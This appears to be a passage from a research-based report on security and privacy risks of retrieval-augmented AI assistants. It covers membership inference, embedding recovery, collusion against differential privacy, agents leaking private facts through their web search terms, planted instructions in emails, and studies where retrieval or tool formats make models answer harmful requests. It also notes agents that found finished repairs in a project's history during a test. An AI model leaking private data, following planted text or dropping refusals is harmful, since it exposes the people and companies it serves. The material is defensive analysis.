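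*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and Suri, 2025) describes an attack that tests whether a document is in the store by asking 30 natural questions that an assistant could answer only with that document. For the leaked letter, one might be "Which clause lets us end the bracket contract early?" Simple detectors flagged earlier attacks up to 76 times as often as this one. When set to wrongly identify 1% of absent documents as present, the new attack correctly identified about twice as many stored documents as previous methods.

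Testing a document cost less than $0.02, so an attacker could check 1,000 documents for under $20. That would take 30,000 questions, so a daily limit on questions would hinder the attacker more than the price would. The attacker also has to know enough of each document to write the questions. An assistant that checks permissions could not answer them for an outsider, so the attack matters most for public assistants that search private records.

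### Noise, encryption and secure hardware

Other protections try to hide the store's contents from people who can copy or query it. The simplest adds random noise to each embedding. Morris and colleagues found a noise level that reduced the quality of search results by about 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original level. They presented this as a basic check against a simple attack. An attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might recover more.

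Another proposal multiplies all the embeddings by a secret number. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) explains that this fails because an attacker can remove the number without knowing it, by dividing each embedding by its own length. For example, if the secret number is 7, the question's embedding from the first section, (1, 2, 2), becomes (7, 14, 14). Dividing either version by its length gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3).

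Encrypting the stored index protects the data if a disk or backup is stolen. But an ordinary search has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, and an attacker who controls the running server can read them while they are decrypted. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting the server calculate with encrypted numbers. If each of the company's 200,000 embeddings had 1,536 numbers, comparing them all with a question would take about 307 million multiplications, each much slower than with unencrypted numbers. *Trans-RAG* (2026) describes the method as impractical for real-time search.

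Secure hardware is faster. Some processors can keep a program's memory encrypted so that even the server's operator can't read it, and the search runs inside that protected area on ordinary numbers. The company has to rent machines with this feature and trust the chip's manufacturer, and the search will still answer any question submitted with valid credentials.

*Trans-RAG* belongs to a newer group of designs that build permissions into the embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes some that rotate embeddings differently for each access policy. Applying the same rotation to a question and a document preserves their similarity score, while applying different rotations lowers the score. A rotation hides the original numbers but preserves the distances between all documents that share it. Since vec2vec learns from such patterns, a secret rotation may be weak protection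 on its own.

Differential privacy makes a different promise, which is that nobody can learn much about any single document from the system's output. A system $M$ has this property if, for any two stores $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one document, and any set of outputs $S$,

$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]$$

A smaller ε means more noise and better privacy. At ε = 4, adding a document can make an output at most 55 times as likely. At ε = 16, the limit is about 8.9 million times, which guarantees almost no privacy.

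*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) shows that when a system gives each account its own privacy allowance, an attacker can learn more by opening several accounts. Each account receives different random noise, and averaging the results cancels much of it. The test measured how well the attacker could tell a store that contained a document from one that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At ε = 16, the score rose from 0.598 with one account to 0.814 with 20. At the stricter setting of ε = 4, 20 accounts reached only 0.611.

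This protection works for questions about many documents, such as the average delay across all suppliers, but it conflicts with the company assistant's main job. The answer to a question about one supplier's payment terms depends on one contract, so a system that hid the influence of any single document would have to hide that answer too.

*SoK* scored proposed protections from 0 to 1 for their relevance and maturity in the research. Access control for vector databases scored 0.65 for relevance but only 0.17 for maturity, while differential privacy scored 0.50 and 0.27. The scores describe academic papers, but ordinary databases have enforced permissions for decades. For the company, checking permissions during the search would prevent more of the likely leaks than any of the cryptographic methods and slow the search far less than homomorphic encryption.

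### Secrets in the agent's own web searches

An agent that can read private documents and search the web may reveal the documents' contents through its search terms. Suppose an employee asks the agent to compare a bracket supplier's prices with the market. The agent reads the contract, then searches the web for "steel bracket suppliers below £2.40 per unit". Nobody planted an instruction or attacked anything, but the search engine's operator now has a good idea of what the employee's company pays.

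Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied what such searches reveal when combined. They built 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternate between invented companies' private files and public web pages. They gave a second language model only the agent's web searches, in order, and tested whether it could infer private facts.

In one example, an agent searches twice for how much a grocery company's online traffic grew in 2020. The answer, 15%, is in a private file. The agent's next search is about a different subject but includes the figure 15%. An observer who reads all three searches can infer the fact, even though no single search contains it.

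With the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the observer learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. Telling models to protect private information reduced leakage for some but not others. Training the model only to do better research increased leakage, probably because specific searches find better answers. When Gurung and colleagues also penalised revealing searches during training, leakage fell to 6.5% and accuracy still rose from 48.7% to 58.1%.

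The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into leaking and assumed an observer who sees every search, so agents should leak less often in ordinary work. A company that rents a commercial model also can't use the training method. But the result suggests that agents reveal more than their tasks require.

Several of the earlier designs don't prevent this leak. The two-flag rule doesn't apply until an outsider's text has also entered the session, so an assistant that has read only the contract can still include the price in its first web search. Using cached web pages keeps the request from reaching the sites, but the provider that stores the pages still receives the search terms.

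The confidentiality rule in FIDES would block the search because the search company isn't among the contract's permitted readers. It would also block a harmless search for "steel bracket suppliers" if the assistant wrote it after reading the contract, since the label depends on what the assistant had read, whether or not the query reveals any of it. Doing the web research before opening the contract works for comparing prices, but not when the employee wants to know whether a company named only in the contract has gone bankrupt. That search has to include the name, so someone at the employee's company has to decide whether to allow it.

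## Does leaving retrieval out make an organisation safer?

Whether leaving retrieval out makes a company safer depends on what replaces it. An assistant with no document store can't leak documents from one, but employees would still need information such as a supplier's payment terms, and they would get it some other way.

### What each substitute removes

The simplest substitute for retrieval is to have the model answer from its training alone. Neither the supplier's email nor the contract enters its input, so the first condition for an attack isn't met, but the model can't give the payment terms.

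An employee can instead find the contract with an ordinary file search, then paste or upload it. She has little reason to upload an email about delivery dates. But if she does, the model will read the hidden line in it, even if the email would have ranked too low to be retrieved.

With a long context, the company puts the same fixed set of documents into every prompt. Some models accept a million tokens, enough for about 7,700 of the company's 200,000 chunks at 130 tokens each. Someone has to choose those chunks and can leave out the mailbox. But any text an attacker planted in the set would reach the model with every question, and every user could ask about every document in it.

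Agentic search changes the least, because the mailbox is still part of the agent's corpus.

| Way of working | Stored index | Condition it removes | What planted text in a file can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of an index | Yes | None | Reach the model when it ranks in the top five |
| Model alone | No | Text gets into the corpus | Nothing, unless someone pastes it in |
| Pasted or uploaded files | No, but saved chats may keep copies | None, though the first becomes rarer | Reach the model when an employee picks the file |
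| Long context with a fixed set | No, but the company keeps the set | The first, if staff catch all planted text | Reach the model with every question |
| Agentic search | No | None | Reach the model when the agent opens the file |

Under the invented figures from the first section, the supplier's email had a 2.25% chance of success with an index. If the company put the same email in a long context, no search would have to find it, so the chance would double to 4.5%. If employees chose files themselves and one in 50 uploaded the email, the chance would be 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.1%. It would be lower still in a chat assistant that has no tools and can't load outside images.

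### Harmful answers with and without retrieval

Retrieval can also make a model answer questions it should refuse, even when nobody has planted malicious text in the documents. This matters if staff or customers might ask the assistant for help with fraud or malware.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first without retrieval and then with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. A separate model judged the answers. Eight of the 11 models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval, and the rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

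The search returned a passage with a harmful answer for only 5.3% of questions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some models, grouped by what the search found.

| Model | No retrieval | Only harmless passages | At least one harmful passage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
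| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The harmful passages mostly concerned malware, so the last column partly reflects a different mix of questions. Gemma's low rate with harmless passages is also misleading, because the model was poor at using retrieved text and refused 22% of harmless questions in another test.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five smaller models as agents that could decide when to search. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused in one of the study's two sets. The "refusals removed" column is for a version of the model altered to refuse less.

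| Model | No retrieval | Refusals removed | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 10% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 58% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 24% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 86% | 46% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | Not tested | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The margins of error reach 12 percentage points, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In further tests with Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and improving the search made little difference. On harmless requests, Llama's safety score was about the same with and without web search.

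### Why harmless documents change refusals

An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to prompts to summarise passages. The model may treat the question as an ordinary reading task and answer as helpfully as possible.

The unsafe answers showed two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful details from its training, although it was instructed to use only the passages.

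*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models with 320 harmful requests. When an agent fetched a relevant web page before answering, the share of harmful answers rose from 28.7% to 47.1%, and the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.80 to 2.66. Pages that warned against the behaviour still raised the average to 2.25, while with pages on unrelated subjects it was 1.72.

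The harmful details were often missing from the warning pages, so the model must have supplied them. When the researchers masked words specific to the subject, the model refused again. A relevant page seems to make the model give out knowledge it would otherwise withhold.

Pasting the page's text into the prompt gave an average of 2.47, so an employee who pastes in files avoids only a small part of this effect.

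### Newer tests and possible fixes

The effect was much smaller in most of the commercial models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Warning pages raised the harm score by 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, but by 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, found more mixed results in five open models. They asked 346 harmful questions and supplied the documents directly, so search quality couldn't affect the results. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents covered the same subject but didn't answer the question, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or below it. Phi-4 was slightly above its usual rate, and only Qwen 2.5 was clearly higher.

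The results may differ from the Bloomberg study's because the researchers defined a harmless document differently. An and colleagues counted a passage as harmful only if two models both classified it that way, so some useful passages may have been counted as harmless. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used a model to check that the related documents didn't contain the answer. They didn't test commercial models, because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

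Some of the change may also come from giving a model tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests as a chatbot and as an agent, and it refused 58% of them as a chatbot but 3% as an agent. The main cause of the drop was the structured format, usually JSON, in which developers describe tools to a model. Agentic search needs such descriptions too, so dropping the index wouldn't help.

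An organisation can make its agents safer without giving up retrieval. Pan and colleagues had the model judge each request using plain-text tool descriptions before the agent could act. Across four models, this raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. It also cut the success rate of instructions planted in tool results from 25.6% to 2.5%. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained search agents to give useful answers and avoid unsafe searches. Their rate of harmful output was over 90% lower than that of agents trained only to be useful, though the test covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

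These results are a reason to test the company assistant with retrieval switched on, because the model may refuse less often than it does as a plain chatbot. They are a weak reason to leave retrieval out, because the employees in the example ask about payment terms and the largest effects appeared in small or old models.

### What an agent loses without an index

A model is of little use for questions about documents it can't see. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also asked their five models harmless factual questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly without a document and 82% to 92% when given one containing the answer. A real search would sometimes miss that document, so the gain in practice would be smaller.

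Agentic search keeps most of this benefit, but researchers disagree about how it compares with semantic search, which searches an index by meaning. Much of the evidence comes from programming, where Claude Code and Cline already work without an index.

The best-known figures come from Cursor, which sells a programming agent with semantic search. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Jain, 2025) reports that adding semantic search to an agent that already had grep made its answers about code 12.5% more accurate on average, with gains from 6.5% to 23.5% depending on the model.

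Cursor also ran a live test in which some users' agents had semantic search and others had only tools such as grep. Users kept 0.3% more of the agent's code when it had semantic search, and 2.6% more in projects with at least 1,000 files. Requests that showed dissatisfaction rose by 2.2% without semantic search. Many live requests need no search, which lowers the average effect. Cursor gives no sample sizes, and AI Engineer notes that the results predate Composer 2, a later version of Cursor's own model.

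GitHub also has a stake in semantic search, which it added to its Copilot coding agent in March 2026. Its *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports a smaller benefit, with tasks taking 2% less time and no change in quality.

Cognition, which sells the opposite approach, says in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) that its agents often spent over 60% of their first turn looking for relevant code. It claims that its specialised search models match leading models at finding code and take about a tenth of the time.

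Research papers don't settle the question either. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* found a much larger gap than Cursor did. Semantic search answered 65.2% of questions correctly, and agentic search answered 46.2%. Each correct answer also cost less than half as much with semantic search. In the agentic design, one agent planned the work and another searched. About 42% of its failures happened when one agent passed work to the other, and these failures usually produced a confident wrong answer. An agent that does its own searching might avoid many of them.

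*ContextBench* (2026) compared five programming agents running GPT-5. An agent using simple shell commands found much of the code it needed, and more complicated systems sometimes did worse. Tests on conversation histories by Sen and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm PwC, also favoured grep.

The choice of model may matter more than the choice of search. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), agents running four open models had to identify exactly which files a repair should change. Across 30 cases, the weakest model succeeded 3% of the time and the strongest 30%. The researchers discarded their first results because the agents could find the finished repair in the project's history.

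An agent may lose little by working without an index on a small project. The company assistant could lose more, because a question about payment terms may share no words with the clause that answers it. None of these tests used a mailbox of suppliers' emails, so they don't measure how much it would lose.

### Long context compared with retrieval

A long context avoids missed searches because the model receives every document in the set. It often gives more accurate answers too. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) found this using 162 questions and two small models, and *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found it using two standard collections of long documents.

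| Test | Long context | Retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, "mini" model | 75.9% | 67.3% by meaning, 62.4% by keyword |
| *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, "nano" model | 70.4% | 63.6% by meaning, 59.3% by keyword |
| *Beyond the Context Window*, LongBench v2 | 58.4% | 41.2% |
| *Beyond the Context Window*, Infinity-Bench | 52.1% | 36.8% |

The gap between long context and semantic search for the "mini" model is 14 questions. *Beyond the Context Window* also used a basic retrieval system, as a baseline for its own hybrid design. The hybrid tries retrieval first and sends only 18.2% of questions to a long-context model. It scored 56.9% on LongBench v2 at an average of $0.024 per question, compared with $0.082 for using long context every time.

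Other results depend on the model. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gave models equal amounts of text, either retrieved passages or a random selection that also contained the evidence. GPT-5 did about equally well with both, while GPT-4o did better with retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well with both at 50,000 tokens, but at 90,000 it scored 25 points higher with the random selection.

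Long contexts also have limits. *SagaScale* (2026), a test on full-length novels, found no overall advantage for them because some books were too long for the models to read. In *Beyond the Context Window*, accuracy fell by 14 points when the relevant fact was in the middle of 500,000 tokens.

Putting documents directly into a long context works for a staff handbook and a few product manuals that everyone may read. But the company's full corpus would need about 26 million tokens, and giving every user the same set of contracts would remove the permission checks that stop the warehouse supervisor from seeing prices.

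### Do bans drive staff to unapproved tools?

People who oppose leaving retrieval out often argue that, without it, employees will paste the same documents into personal AI accounts. A commentator quoted in HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* says outright bans tend to backfire. This is an opinion about AI bans in general, and surveys support it only indirectly.

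Unapproved use is common. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 office workers at large companies, commissioned by the software company PagerDuty. TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* reports that two in three had used AI tools they knew their employer didn't permit. More than half had been informally told to stop. According to HCAMag, 43% had put work correspondence into public AI tools, and about a third had shared customer or financial data.

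Other surveys asked about attitudes. The security company BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and US, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. In a survey described in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*, nearly a third said they would keep using AI tools despite a ban and possible disciplinary action. People may not do what they say they would when their jobs are at risk. BlackFog also benefits if companies worry about unapproved tools.

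Providing approved tools doesn't solve the problem either. In a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries, reported by Dynamic Business, 88% of those whose employer provided AI also used personal AI tools for work. One reason may be that the approved tools aren't good enough. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* offers that interpretation of a Cybernews survey in which 59% of US employees used unapproved tools.

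These figures cover AI tools of every kind, so none of them measures the effect of withholding retrieval alone. An employee who has an approved chatbot without document search may behave differently from one who has no chatbot. A company could measure the effect by connecting retrieval for some departments and not others, then comparing how often staff in each group upload documents to outside AI services.

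If even a modest number of employees turn to personal AI accounts, that could cancel the benefit of leaving retrieval out. Suppose adding retrieval would raise the yearly chance of a serious leak by five percentage points, and each employee who uses a personal account raises it by half a point. Ten such employees would add as much risk as retrieval would. The company would also be less able to detect a leak, since its permission checks and logs don't cover personal accounts.

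### When omission helps and when it moves the risk

Leaving retrieval out is the better choice when the work doesn't need private documents, such as drafting a job advertisement or explaining a spreadsheet formula. It is also better when an employee can easily supply the one document a question requires. An employee asking about the payment terms could paste the relevant clause into a chat assistant that has no tools. The supplier's email would stay out of the model's input, and nobody would have to secure an index. But if finding each clause took three minutes and staff asked 100 such questions a day, they would spend five hours a day finding clauses.

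That drawback may be acceptable for a company whose prices are valuable enough to attract a custom attack. It is harder to justify for a purchasing department that compares dozens of contracts a day, because staff would be tempted to upload whole folders or use their own accounts.

Replacing the index with agentic search over the same mailbox mostly moves the risk from the index to the search. The company no longer has stored embeddings to protect, but the intruder in the supplier's account can still send much the same email.
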